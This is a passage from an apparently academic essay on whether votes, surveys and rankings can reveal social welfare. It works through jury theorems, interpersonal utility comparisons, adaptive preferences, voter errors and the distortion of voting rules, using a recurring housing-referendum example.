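Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, found both effects in 127 multiple-choice tests he had given to undergraduates. For each test he also scored an imaginary student who always gave the class's most common answer. The average student scored 61.7 percent, the imaginary one 86.6 percent, and the best real student in each class 92.1 percent on average. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer, and new students chose it too when Miller reused the questions in later semesters. His students had at least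 been taught the material, whereas few voters have studied how a housing law affects strangers.

Jeremy Waldron, in the same exchange, quotes Rousseau's view that the people always will the good but do not always see it. Waldron adds that common-good judgments may become less reliable as a society grows, because the issues become more complex and voters find it harder to tell which of their interests other people share. A larger electorate cancels more independent error, but its voters may be less reliable on average.

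### When voters judge only their own interest

Miller extended the theorem to conflicting interests in 1986 by allowing the correct choice for one voter to be wrong for another. Suppose that a share s of the population, greater than one half, gains from an option and everyone else loses. Each person correctly identifies their own interest with probability p and votes accordingly.

People who gain from the option and realise it make up a share sp of the population. People who would lose from it but vote for it by mistake make up (1 − s)(1 − p). The expected vote is therefore

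v = sp + (1 − s)(1 − p) = ½ + 2(s − ½)(p − ½).

If s and p are both above one half, so is v, and a large enough electorate will almost certainly choose the option that serves the majority. But v is closer to one half than p is, unless everyone has the same interest. If 60 percent of people gain and each person is 60 percent reliable, then v = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

The lead shrinks because a correct vote from someone in the minority counts against the majority's interest. The table shows the effect for 101 voters drawn at random from a large population, each with a 60 percent chance of judging their own interest correctly.

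| Share who gain from the option | Expected vote for it | Chance that 101 voters choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.2% | 52% |
| 60% | 52% | 66% |
| 75% | 55% | 84% |
| 90% | 58% | 95% |
| 100% | 60% | 98% |

If the same 101 people were each 60 percent reliable about the common good, they would choose correctly about 98 percent of the time, however divided their interests were. When interests split 60–40, a self-regarding judgment that is 60 percent reliable is as informative as a common-good judgment that is 52 percent reliable, so it would take about 2,600 self-regarding voters to match the 101 people judging the common good.

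People probably know more about their own lives than about everyone's, so it may be too generous to assume that common-good judgments are equally reliable. But they can be a good deal less reliable than self-regarding judgments and still produce as accurate a vote. If interests split 60–40, self-regarding judgments that are 90 percent reliable give the majority's option an expected 58 percent of the vote, and perfectly reliable ones give it only 60 percent. A random sample of 101 people who knew their own interests perfectly would still choose the minority's option about 2 percent of the time, because the sample would sometimes contain more of the minority. This sampling risk disappears if the whole population votes.

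In a large electorate, common-good judgments have an advantage mainly when voters share the same errors. If ten thousand people vote independently and 52 percent are expected to choose the better option, the majority will almost never be wrong, so raising the expected vote to 60 percent adds almost nothing. But if a misleading campaign moves 3 percent of the electorate to the wrong side, the expected vote falls from 52 to 49 percent and the result changes, whereas a 60 percent majority would survive. Common-good judgments can therefore withstand more shared error, though they may also be more prone to it, since people can check a claim about their own rent more easily than one about the whole city.

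A vote total is also weaker evidence of how reliable voters are when their interests differ. Goodin and Estlund show that, under the standard theorem, a 60–40 result in a large electorate implies that voters were either 60 or 40 percent reliable on average. If people vote on their own interests, the same result could come from a 60–40 split in interests with everybody judging correctly, or from a 75–25 split with people judging correctly 70 percent of the time.

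Miller tested the effect of conflicting preferences with American survey data from 1984 and 1988. He simulated referendums on political issues, then simulated elections in which people chose between candidates according to where they thought the candidates stood. Many people were wrong about the candidates, but the two sets of results were close because mistakes on opposite sides partly offset each other. Miller defines a voter's true interest as the preference the voter would have if fully informed, and that preference could include opinions about the country as well as the voter's own life. The simulation is therefore good evidence that errors can cancel between opposing camps, but weaker evidence that people know what is good for them.

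### The majority's interest and the greatest total

Even when the self-regarding version works perfectly, it identifies what is good for most people. This is also the option with the greatest total welfare if everyone has equal stakes. More generally, it is if

s × the average gain of those who gain > (1 − s) × the average loss of those who lose.

With a 60–40 split, the majority's option is best as long as the minority's average loss is less than one and a half times the majority's average gain. In the housing referendum, owners are 90 percent of the voters, but each renter has 100 times as much at stake as an owner. If 101 people were drawn at random from a large city with those proportions, and each was 60 percent reliable about their own interest, a majority would wrongly vote to keep the present limit about 95 percent of the time. Making the voters more reliable or more numerous would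 make this mistake more likely.

Common-good judgments can avoid this without weighted votes, but only if voters know roughly how large the renters' stakes are. If most owners underestimate those stakes badly enough to vote no, the jury theorem implies that a larger electorate makes the wrong result more likely.

The two kinds of judgment also call for different weights. Self-regarding votes should count in proportion to stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue. Independent common-good votes should count according to reliability, and the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Grofman and Feld give the example of nine people, of whom three are 90 percent reliable and six are 60 percent reliable. An ordinary majority vote is right 91 percent of the time. If each of the three has a weight of 2.20 and each of the six has a weight of 0.41, the group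 is right 97 percent of the time, and the six can overrule a two-to-one vote among the three only if they are unanimous. Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes makes some sense for common-good votes, if education makes people better judges of the common good, but it makes no sense for self-regarding votes, because graduates do not generally have more at stake than anyone else.

### Mixed motives

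Real electorates contain both self-interested and common-good voters, and a mixture can do better than self-interest alone. In the earlier 60–40 split, with equal stakes and everyone 60 percent reliable, suppose half of the minority vote for the common good instead of their own. The expected vote for the better option then rises from 52 to 56 percent, and the chance that 101 voters choose it rises from 66 to about 89 percent. Berndt Rasmussen proves that, in general, replacing a self-interested voter with an equally reliable common-good voter never makes the correct result less likely.

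Jonathan Wolff's 1994 example of a mixed group appears to contradict this. A measure serves 40 people out of 100, who all vote for it. Another 12 misjudge the common good and vote for it too, so it passes with 52 votes. Wolff also assumed that the 40 are no better than the other 60 at judging the common good, so 8 of them think the measure is for the common good, which makes 20 people in all. The measure passes although the other 80 think it is bad for the group. Wolff concluded that nobody can rely on democratic decisions to reveal "either the majority interest or the common good" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives*, 2024).

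Berndt Rasmussen blamed the 12 mistakes instead of the mixture, because a purely self-interested group with 12 mistakes gets the same result. But in her group, only members of the majority make mistakes. If a fifth of the 40 had misjudged their interest too, the measure would have received 32 + 12 = 44 votes and failed.

Another test of her reply keeps Wolff's assumptions about accuracy and changes only who answers which question. Wolff assumes that people always know their own interest and are right about the common good 80 percent of the time.

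| What the 40 vote on | What the 60 vote on | Votes for the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Own interest | Own interest | 40 |
| Common good | Common good | 20 |
| Own interest | Common good | 52 |
| Common good | Own interest | 8 |

The measure passes only in Wolff's mixed case, where some people vote on their own interest and others on the common good. As Berndt Rasmussen says, the wrong result requires mistakes, but here it also requires a particular division of motives. The 60 who voted on the common good would have served it better by voting on their own interest, which coincides with it and which they judge more accurately. Her theorem does not rule this out, because she assumes that people are as reliable about the common good as about their own interest.

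Miller's version of the jury theorem shows how large the difference in accuracy has to be. The majority can expect to win if

s/(1 − s) > (minority's reliability − ½)/(majority's reliability − ½).

In Wolff's example, the left side is 60/40 = 1.5 and the right side is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, so the minority wins. The majority would win if its members were right about the common good more than 83 percent of the time. It would also win, by 52 votes to 48, if its members were still right 80 percent of the time and a tenth of the minority misjudged their own interest.

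Weighting votes by stakes does not remove the problem. Suppose the owners in the weighted housing referendum vote in their own interest, while the renters try to judge everyone's good. If five of the ten renters overestimate what the owners would lose and vote no, the measure fails, as it did when five renters sided with their parents.

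## The case that pooled answers do not measure welfare

Every sum in the housing referendum treats a renter's 100 and an owner's 1 as amounts of the same thing. The economist Lionel Robbins doubted that anyone could show that they are. In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he retold a story about an official in British India who explained Bentham's principle to a Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he knew of no observation that would prove him wrong.

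### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Robbins was willing to count everyone equally in politics, but he thought this was a moral convention that economists shouldn't present as a scientific finding. People often credit him with the stronger claim that comparisons between people are meaningless, but as an article in Mises Wire points out, he did not make it. Arrow went further and left such comparisons out of his theory. If nobody can compare the residents' gains, there is no total of 1,000 for a survey to estimate, however honestly people answer.

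The doubt matters less when the totals are far apart. Defeat of the housing measure would have the higher total only if an owner's unit were worth more than about 11 of a renter's. Giving the owners the Brahmin's ratio of ten would still produce only 900 for defeat, against 1,000 for passage. Many real decisions are much closer than the housing vote.

John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that people compare each other's gains all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's place with that person's tastes. He thought human reactions follow the same basic psychological laws, so two people in the same situation should feel much the same once an observer has allowed for differences in taste, upbringing and health. On this view, a bad comparison is usually due to a lack of information. He also imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of becoming anyone in the group. In the referendum,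 the observer's expected utility from each result equals the residents' average utility, so the observer would prefer passage. The thought experiment explains why an impartial person would care about average utility, but it can't establish that the residents' units of utility match, because the observer has to compare the two kinds of life before valuing the gamble.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Yew-Kwang Ng follows the nineteenth-century economist Edgeworth and suggests measuring happiness in units of the smallest increase a person can notice. Experiments can then help compare people's happiness, but the comparison still requires some moral judgment. If one person can distinguish 200 steps between misery and bliss and another only 100, the first person's whole range counts twice as much as the second's.

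In 1944, Abba Lerner granted that nobody can compare satisfactions directly, and asked how a planner should divide a fixed income without such comparisons. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called Lerner's proof "interesting and elegant". Suppose two people share an income of 100. One gets satisfaction of √x from an income of x and the other gets 2√x, but the planner doesn't know which is which.

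| Division | Total if the larger share goes to the right person | Total if it goes to the wrong person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 80–20 | 22.4 | 17.9 | 20.1 |

A planner who knew the two people would choose 80–20. A planner who has to guess gains 1.1 by guessing right and loses 3.3 by guessing wrong, so the unequal division is worth trying only with at least 74 percent confidence. The result holds for any two utility functions f and g with diminishing returns. If the shares are 50 + d and 50 − d, the expected total is

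½[f(50 + d) + f(50 − d)] + ½[g(50 + d) + g(50 − d)],

and diminishing returns make each bracket largest when d is zero.

Pivato's theorem about noisy reports uses a similar idea, since unknown differences between people's units average out if neither side's units are larger on the whole. But a planner's ignorance is not evidence that the odds are equal. *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007) identifies the assumption of equal odds as the most controversial part of Lerner's argument. Friedman's *Lerner on the Economics of Control* (1947) objects instead to Lerner's goal. If a test showed that a hundred Americans were vastly better than everyone else at turning income into satisfaction, Lerner's reasoning would give them enormous incomes, and Friedman doubted that Lerner would accept this.

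Lerner's argument therefore supports counting everyone's units equally only until there is evidence of a systematic difference. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Arthur Pigou discussed one such difference, that a rich man's upbringing might enable him to get more satisfaction than a poor man from the same thousand pounds. He answered that poor people's tastes have adjusted to poverty and would change if a higher income lasted. His answer supports redistribution, but it also means that what poor people want today may be an unreliable guide to what would benefit them.

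### Wants that adapt to deprivation

People who can't have something may stop wanting it, without deciding to, because wanting it is painful. The philosopher Jon Elster examined this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster asked why the satisfaction of wants should be a standard for social choice if a lack of options has shaped those wants.

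The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen cited a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although widows were generally more deprived. Sen concluded that the widows had come to accept their condition. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh who had no clean water. They apparently had no sense that anything was wrong until a government programme taught them about their situation.

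Respondents share this kind of adaptation error, so a larger survey doesn't correct it. Suppose the ten renters in the housing referendum have moved so often that they no longer expect to stay anywhere, and each reports that passage would be worth only 5. Their reported gains total 50, less than the owners' losses of 90, so the measure fails. Weighting votes by stakes doesn't help if the planner takes the stakes from the same reports. Common-good judgments also go wrong if the owners believe those reports.

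Whether the renters are mistaken depends on what well-being is. If they really don't mind moving, a hedonist may agree that they have little to lose. But even a hedonist shouldn't conclude this just because their desires are weak. Pigou distinguishes how much people want something from how much satisfaction it brings them (*Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, 2017, first published in 1951). A woman who has stopped longing for more food may still feel much better when she gets it.

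Dismissing contented answers as adapted risks paternalism, because it lets a researcher overrule anyone's opinion of their own life. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher of disability, has pointed out that this reasoning would discredit disabled people who say that their lives are going well. Uma Narayan, writing about veiled women in Delhi, argued that outsiders mistake a bargain for submission. The women disliked some aspects of veiling and valued others, and they complied partly because defiance would have had serious consequences. Sen's widows may likewise have known that they were ill and seen no point in saying so. If so, researchers needed to give them a safer way to answer rather than correct their wants.

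Harsanyi offered a less intrusive standard, under which he counted the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing. Nussbaum's village fits this account quite well, because the women began to object once they had learned more. Nussbaum replied that information alone may not be enough for someone who lives with intimidation or has never been treated as an equal. She argued that anyone who also requires those conditions to be removed has already made a judgment about how people should live.

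The adaptation argument is strongest when people change their answers after living with a real alternative. If they still prefer what they had, a researcher has much less reason to overrule them. A single survey can't distinguish the two cases.

### Good intentions and shared mistakes

The economist Bryan Caplan worries less about what people want than about what they believe. Caplan (2006), in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, argues from four premises:

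1. Most voters support whatever they think is best for society. Their material interests predict their votes poorly.
2. They have mistaken beliefs about economics, and the mistakes mostly run in the same direction.
3. They have little reason to correct these beliefs, because one vote almost never changes a result. A comforting false belief costs the person who holds it next to nothing.
4. Politicians who want to win give voters the policies they ask for.

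Caplan accepts that random errors cancel out. If 99 percent of voters chose at random between two candidates, their votes would split about evenly and the informed 1 percent would decide the election. But he denies that voters' actual errors are random. In an essay also called *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, he cites a survey that asked Americans and professional economists why the economy was not doing better. Of the non-economists, 47 percent called "too many immigrants" a major reason, while 80 percent of the economists said it was not a reason at all. Adjusting for income, job security, gender and race narrowed the overall gap between the two groups' answers only slightly, and adjusting for party and ideology widened it a little.

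These adjustments answer the suspicion that economists merely hold the opinions of comfortable people, but they don't show that economists are better judges of the common good. The survey question was about the economy's performance, and someone who agrees with economists about that may still give more weight than they do to the people a policy harms.

Other evidence suggests that good intentions can distract people from results. In six experiments with 2,759 French participants, *Laypeople have difficulty processing efficiency when assessing environmental policies* (2025) found that people were rather insensitive to how much a policy achieved. They rated an ineffective policy with an altruistic motive as more commendable than a selfishly motivated one that cut carbon emissions dramatically. They supported the altruistic but inefficient policies only slightly less than the selfish and efficient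 ones.

Caplan concludes that irrational unselfish voters are probably more dangerous than irrational selfish ones. If everyone overestimates the social benefits of price controls on petrol, unselfish voters will all support them, including the owners of oil companies. Selfish owners would vote against the controls to protect their profits, even though they believed the controls were good for society. If voters' beliefs are true, unselfishness is an advantage, because people don't need a personal reason to support a good policy.

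A town may still adopt a bad policy when everyone votes selfishly. Suppose 100 people vote on a price cap that will cause shortages. Seventy are drivers who each expect to gain 1 but will actually lose 1, and thirty are shareholders who correctly expect to lose 5 each. The cap passes by 100 to 0 if everyone votes for what they believe is the common good, and by 70 to 30 if everyone votes selfishly. It fails, by 150 to 70, only if votes are weighted by how much each person expects to gain or lose.

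Caplan's premises still count more against common-good judgments than against self-regarding ones. A person needs some theory of trade to judge whether immigration is good for the country, but not to say whether the past year went well for them. People also suffer from their mistakes about their own lives. In Caplan's example, underestimating the harms of heavy drinking can ruin the drinker's life, while underestimating the benefits of immigration usually changes nothing for the person who makes that mistake. He adds that voters see the current state of the economy fairly accurately, despite their mistakes about which policies improve it. His argument is therefore mainly against asking people what a policy will do, and people can misjudge a policy's effects on themselves as well as on others.

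### A selfish voter needs to understand policy too

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) tested this in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*. In their laboratory experiment, pairs of participants played a game for money. Each player could either cooperate, which gave the other player more than it cost, or defect. After five rounds, participants chose whether to keep the game as it was or add a small tax on cooperating and a larger one on defecting.

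In an example with the same structure, each player starts with 5. Cooperating costs a player 2 and gives the other player 6. The tax is 1 for cooperating and 4 for defecting.

| Your choice | Other player's choice | You get without the tax | You get with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 3 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 11 | 7 |
| Defect | Defect | 5 | 1 |

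The tax lowers the payoff in every row. But without it, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both get 5. The tax makes cooperating the better choice, so both get 8. A player who overlooks this change and expects the other to keep defecting compares the 5 they get without the tax with the 2 they would get under it, and rejects the tax. If the other player is certain to defect without the tax, accepting it raises a player's expected payoff only if the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate under it.

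Most participants rejected the tax because they underestimated how much it would change other people's behaviour. The tax was in their own interest as well as everyone else's, so selfishness did not prevent this mistake.

A later version of the experiment isolated self-interest more completely. In *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy*, Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini (2025) paired 701 people in the UK with players whose moves came from earlier sessions, so each participant's choices affected only their own earnings. The tax was still unpopular. Its supporters were mainly people who did well on reasoning tests and had learned that their opponent did too. Caplan's explanation, that voters indulge false beliefs because one vote hardly matters, can't account for this mistake, because each participant chose the game alone and a false belief cost them money directly.

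The design of a policy can make the mistake less harmful. *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,104 participants. Among those offered the tax, 72.5 percent preferred the original game. Another group was instead offered a reform that rewarded anyone who cooperated while the other player defected, at the defector's expense. This reform looks attractive even to someone who expects others not to change their behavior, and only 30 percent of this group preferred the original game. Experience also helped. When the people offered the tax voted again after five more rounds, fewer of them preferred the original game. But participants could see exactly what they had earned, which is rarely possible with a real tax or housing law.

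### Measuring lives instead of asking about them

Economists who took Robbins's doubts seriously looked for ways to assess policies without comparing people's utilities. Andrea Scarantino's *Values in Economic Science* dates this "New Welfare Economics" to 1939. A policy passes one of its tests, proposed by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the winners could compensate the losers in money and still come out ahead. Suppose each of the ten renters could pay at most £900 to have the housing measure pass, while each of the ninety owners would need £200 to accept it. The renters could raise at most £9,000 and the owners would need £18,000, so the measure fails the test. The renters may still have far more at stake, because giving up £900 can be a much larger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one.

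Caplan would rely less on voting and more on markets and experts. He suggests, for example, that a council of economists could strike down wasteful laws. In markets, people bear more of the consequences of their own mistakes, but people with more money have more influence. A council could correct popular errors about trade, but its members would still need a way to learn how much a law matters to the people it affects.

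Sen and Nussbaum would look at what people are able to do and be, which they call capabilities, such as living a long life, being well nourished or moving about freely. Income is an incomplete substitute, because someone who needs a wheelchair must spend more to be equally mobile. Health records can reveal deprivation that surveys miss. Sen observed that people in the Indian state of Kerala lived much longer than people in the state of Bihar but reported more illness, probably because better schooling and medical care had made them more aware of it. A government that assigned doctors by reported illness alone would have favored Kerala, where the need was smaller.

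But health measurements capture little of people's pain, loneliness or fear unless someone asks them. City records could show how many renters would have to move, but not which of them would be glad to leave and which would lose their only friends.

The measurements also need weights before anyone can combine them. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which Sen helped to design, converts life expectancy, schooling and income into scores between 0 and 1 and takes their geometric mean:

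HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3).

A country that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 gets 0.69, while one that scores 0.7 on all three gets 0.70. This ranking depends on the formula, so the data alone don't show that people in the second country are better off. Nussbaum answers with a list of ten central capabilities, each of which a just society must secure up to some minimum. Sen prefers to leave the weights to public discussion, which again relies on common-good judgments.

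Health services often take their weights from surveys in which people say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a particular illness. The British study of personal and social choices produced weights of a similar kind, and some depended on whether people were choosing for themselves or for others. A statistician who uses such surveys still has to decide which kind of choice to ask about.

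## Whether votes and rankings show how much people stand to gain or lose

Votes and rankings don't record how much each person stands to gain or lose, so they avoid the exaggerated answers and mismatched units that are a problem in surveys that ask for amounts. A city that counts votes or rankings may still choose the option that produces the most welfare, but only if people's preferences are linked to how much they have at stake.

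### How much a ranking can hide

Distortion measures what a voting rule can lose because it never sees amounts. Suppose voters have utilities of zero or more, and rank the options in order of utility. Let a* be the option with the highest social welfare, and f(π) the option that rule f selects from the rankings π. Then

dist(f) = the largest possible value of sw(a*) / sw(f(π)),

over all the utilities that voters could have. A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option, while one with a distortion of 5 may select an option with only a fifth of the available welfare.

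If a rule always gives the same result for the same rankings, its distortion has no limit. Flanigan and colleagues show this with 100 voters, of whom 50 prefer a to b and 50 prefer b to a. The rule has to select one of them, say a. If each supporter of a gains only 1 from it, while each supporter of b would have gained 100 from b, then b's total of 5,000 is 100 times a's total of 50. If b's supporters would have gained a million each, b's total would be a million times a's, but the ballots would look the same. A rule that selected b would do just as badly if the gains were reversed. A coin toss, which ignores the ballots, would achieve at least half of the best total on average.

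The ratio also depends on the zero point of the utility scale. It is about 11 in the housing referendum because each resident's worse option has a utility of 0. If every resident had another 100 units of well-being whatever the result, the totals would be 11,000 and 10,090. The ratio would then be only 1.09, although the city would still lose 910 units by voting no.

Theorists often obtain finite limits by restricting the utilities people can have. One common assumption is that each voter's utilities add up to 1. This would give a renter and an owner equal stakes in the housing referendum, even if one of them had much more to gain or lose. Another is that voters and options can be placed on a map, with each voter's loss equal to their distance from the chosen option. Under this assumption, the total loss from the best voting rules is never more than three times the smallest possible.

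Suppose 49 people live beside one possible site for a clinic, and 51 live about halfway between it and a second site a kilometre away. If the 51 slightly prefer the second site, it wins the vote, and people travel 74.5 kilometres in total instead of the 25.5 they would travel to the first. The ratio between these totals can't get much worse, because people who are nearly indifferent between two distant sites must be far from both. But distances on a map can't represent the owners in the housing referendum, who are nearly indifferent because neither result affects them much.

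Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, asks what officials can learn from a vote on a proposal if they already know how well off people are now. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everybody votes for whatever is better for them. The utility a person would get from the proposal is therefore between their current utility and 1 if they vote for it, and between 0 and their current utility if they vote against it. Averaging these limits over all voters gives a range for the proposal's welfare.

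Dividing the utilities in the housing referendum by 100 gives renters 0 and owners 0.01 under the present limit, for an average of 0.009. Ten percent vote yes, so the average under the proposal lies between 0 and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. That range includes 0.009. Manski proves that such a range always includes the status quo's welfare, so the vote can't show which option is better.

Officials can still choose the option with the smaller worst-case loss. Keeping the limit could cause a loss of up to 0.1 and lifting it a loss of up to 0.009, so the city should lift it. In general, this rule adopts a proposal if its share of the vote exceeds the average welfare of the status quo, so changes are easier to pass when people are badly off.

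But the result depends heavily on the scale. If officials thought someone might lose as much as 100 from the measure, the scale would have to run from −100 to 100. The status quo would then score about 0.505 instead of 0.009, and the measure would need slightly more than half the vote.

### When the average and the middle voter agree

Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, is more optimistic about large populations. He considers the Condorcet winner, an option that would beat every other option in a two-way majority vote. For any two options, each person would gain or lose some amount from having the first instead of the second. The first option has more total welfare if the mean gain is positive, and it wins a majority vote if the median gain is positive. If the mean and median have the same sign for every pair of options, there is a Condorcet winner, and it has the highest total welfare.

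In the housing referendum, the mean gain from passage is 9.1 and the median is −1. A mean and a median are never more than one standard deviation apart, so they must have the same sign if the mean is larger than the standard deviation. Here the standard deviation is about 30, well above the mean, so the signs can differ.

Pivato shows that the signs will probably agree in a large population if people's utilities are independent draws from a suitable distribution. Bell curves qualify because their mean and median are equal. In his example with seven options and 10,000 voters, the chance of any disagreement is below 2.5 percent. That figure depends on two constants he chose for illustration, but it is roughly inversely proportional to the population.

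Pivato proves a similar result for voters who each have an ideal policy. Suppose five residents would like buildings of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 storeys, and each one's loss is the square of the distance from their ideal. The mean and median are both 5, so five storeys wins the vote and also minimises the total loss. If the last resident wanted 22 storeys, the median would still be 5 but the mean would be 8. Five storeys would beat eight by four votes to one, even though its total loss would be 295, compared with 250 for eight. Pivato rules out such lopsided cases by assuming that ideal policies follow a bell curve or have certain other symmetries. He also uses the same formula for everyone's losses, so two people equally far from their ideals have equal losses.

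Pivato concedes that his condition may look like a "heroic assumption", but argues that it is plausible in many populations. A large population alone does not make it plausible. If each resident of a large city independently had a 10 percent chance of gaining 100 from taller buildings and a 90 percent chance of losing 1, the majority would almost certainly vote against the buildings even though the total gains would exceed the total losses. Manski is right to be cautious, because we cannot tell from the votes alone whether the mean and median agree.

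The Borda rule uses more of each ranking. With three options, it gives 2 points to a voter's first choice, 1 to the second and none to the last. Pivato also found conditions under which this rule approximately maximises total utility in a large population. For example, if each utility were a random number between 0 and 1, a voter's first, second and third choices would be worth 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on average. These averages are equally spaced, as Borda points are, so adding up the points is a good substitute for adding up utilities.

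Ranking points are a poor substitute for utility if a point represents a different amount of utility for each group. When the city adds mid-rise buildings to the ballot, the renters rank tall buildings first and the present limit last, while the owners do the opposite. The present limit gets 180 points, mid-rise 100 and tall buildings 20, which is the reverse of their order by social welfare, because a renter's point represents about 50 units of utility and an owner's represents half a unit.

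Giving everyone an equal vote can lower welfare when stakes are unequal, even if people's stakes are unrelated to which side they take. *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"* (Azrieli, 2015) calculates the share of expected welfare that a group loses by using equal votes instead of the best possible weights. Suppose three people with stakes of 8, 1 and 1 are each equally likely to favour either of two options. Always letting the first person decide is best and gives the group an average net gain of 8. Majority rule gives it 5, a loss of 37.5 percent. With stakes of 6, 2 and 2, the loss is about 17 percent. With stakes of 4, 3 and 3, there is no loss, because any two people's combined stakes exceed the third person's.

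Azrieli proves that more unequal stakes never reduce this loss if everyone is equally likely to favour a given option and each person has as much at stake whichever option they favour. The loss is smaller when a landslide is likely. Neither result covers the housing referendum, where the people with high stakes are all on one side.

### When people with little at stake stay at home

Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, argue that turnout can supply the missing information. Voting costs time and effort. In their model, a person votes only if

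cost of voting < stakes × chance that one vote changes the result.

If costs are spread evenly from zero upwards, each group's turnout is proportional to the right-hand side. In the housing referendum, the expected ratio of yes votes to no votes is therefore

(10 × 100) / (90 × 1) × (chance that a yes vote is decisive) / (chance that a no vote is decisive).

The first part of the formula is the ratio of total gains to total losses, about 11. The second part favours whichever side is behind, because an extra vote is more likely to matter to that side. This narrows the renters' lead but can't reverse it, because if yes votes were behind, both parts would be greater than 1 and yes votes would have to be ahead. In a very large city with the same proportions, the formula implies about five yes votes for every no vote.

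When voting is voluntary, the option with more total welfare becomes nearly certain to win as the electorate grows, even if voting costs are not uniformly distributed. In a large electorate, one vote so rarely changes the outcome that only people with very low voting costs turn out, so the result requires only that the lowest part of the cost distribution be the same for everyone. Compulsory voting would remove this effect because people with little at stake could no longer stay home.

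A two-thirds requirement would also bias the result. Supporters of a measure need two votes for every opposing vote, which alone would give opponents' losses twice the weight of supporters' gains. Each opposing vote is also about twice as likely to be decisive. This encourages opponents to turn out, so their losses get four times the weight.

The mechanism depends on the time and effort of voting being unrelated to stakes. Suppose renters work longer hours and have to register again whenever they move. If voting typically took a renter 12 times as much time and effort as an owner, renters' turnout would be one-twelfth of what their stakes warrant, and the measure would fail. If each renter gained only 20 from a measure, a difference of two and a half times would be enough to defeat it.

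The model implies that the share of people who vote approaches zero as the electorate grows, but more than half of eligible voters often turn out in national elections. Many of them presumably vote out of duty or habit, so their turnout is weak evidence of how much they stand to gain or lose.

Krishna and Morgan's published version (2015) allows much more uncertainty about the size of the electorate. It identifies conditions under which majority rule still selects the option with more welfare, and gives examples where majority rule fails when those conditions don't hold. Faravelli and Man's *Generalized majority rules* (2020) adds that holding an election itself reduces welfare. If officials already know which side has more support, then in a large enough population, picking that side without a vote produces more welfare than any voting rule in their model. This is useful advice for a group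 whose members have equal stakes, but in the housing referendum it would impose the result that voluntary turnout is supposed to prevent.

### Weighting ballots when there are many options

A city that knows people's stakes can weight their votes by those stakes. With two options, this always selects the better one, but with more options, the weights have to change for each pair of options. Flanigan and colleagues study how well a city can do if it gives each voter a single weight for the whole election.

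They find that the best possible limit on distortion is about m, the number of options. Plurality rule, under which the option with the most first choices wins, achieves a limit of m if each ballot has a weight equal to the voter's highest utility:

1. The winner of an election with m options gets at least 1/m of the total weight.
2. Each ballot for the winner has a weight equal to that voter's utility from the winner, so the winner's social welfare is at least 1/m of the total weight.
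3. Nobody's utility from any option is greater than the weight of their ballot, so no option's social welfare can be greater than the total weight.

The best option is therefore at most m times as good as the winner.

No rule of this kind can guarantee a ratio below m − 1. Suppose a town with three districts of 100 people each is choosing where to build a clinic, with one possible site in each district and a fourth in the centre. Everyone ranks their own district first and the centre second. The centre could be worth 1 to everybody, as much as their own district, or it could be worth 0, and the rankings and stakes would be the same in either case. If the rule selects the centre, it may produce no welfare. If it selects a district, it produces 100 when the centre might have produced 300.

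The same town shows why most other rules still have unlimited distortion when stakes are known. The centre beats each district by 200 votes to 100, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it also wins under the Borda rule, even though it may be worthless to everyone. Plurality rule avoids this because somebody must rank the winner first. It ignores everything below the first choice, which is usually a weakness but helps here because a second choice may be anything from nearly perfect to useless.

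Rough estimates of stakes are enough to prevent the worst losses. If a city overestimates some people's stakes relative to others' by up to a factor of δ, the distortion rises by at most a factor of δ. This is because overestimating a person's stakes by a factor of three affects the count in the same way as correctly weighting someone whose utilities are three times as large. With four options and errors of up to a factor of three, the limit on distortion rises from 4 to 12. In the original housing referendum, a renter's correct weight is 100, but the measure passes with any weight above 9.

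A city may find it easier to change who takes part than to give some people extra votes. For example, the organizers of an Australian deliberative poll, in which citizens discussed reconciliation between Indigenous and non-Indigenous people, intentionally over-represented Indigenous participants in some discussion groups.

### What concern for others does to a ranking

Stakes can also affect the result if voters take them into account. In Flanigan and colleagues' model of public spirit, voter i values option a at

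vᵢ(a) = (1 − γᵢ) × uᵢ(a) + γᵢ × sw(a)/n,

where γᵢ is the weight on the average utility, sw(a)/n. The threshold of about 0.1 at which owners in the housing referendum switch to yes is, more exactly, 0.099.

The general result starts from the fact that every ballot for a worse option becomes evidence that the option has some value. Suppose everybody has public spirit γ, and N of the n voters rank a above b. Each of them must value a at least as highly as b, so

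(1 − γ) × uᵢ(a) + γ × sw(a)/n ≥ γ × sw(b)/n.

The right-hand side leaves out the voter's own utility from b, which can't be negative. If b has much more social welfare than a, a voter who still prefers a must personally gain a good deal from it. Adding these gains over all N voters gives

sw(b)/sw(a) ≤ (1 − γ)/γ × n/N + 1.

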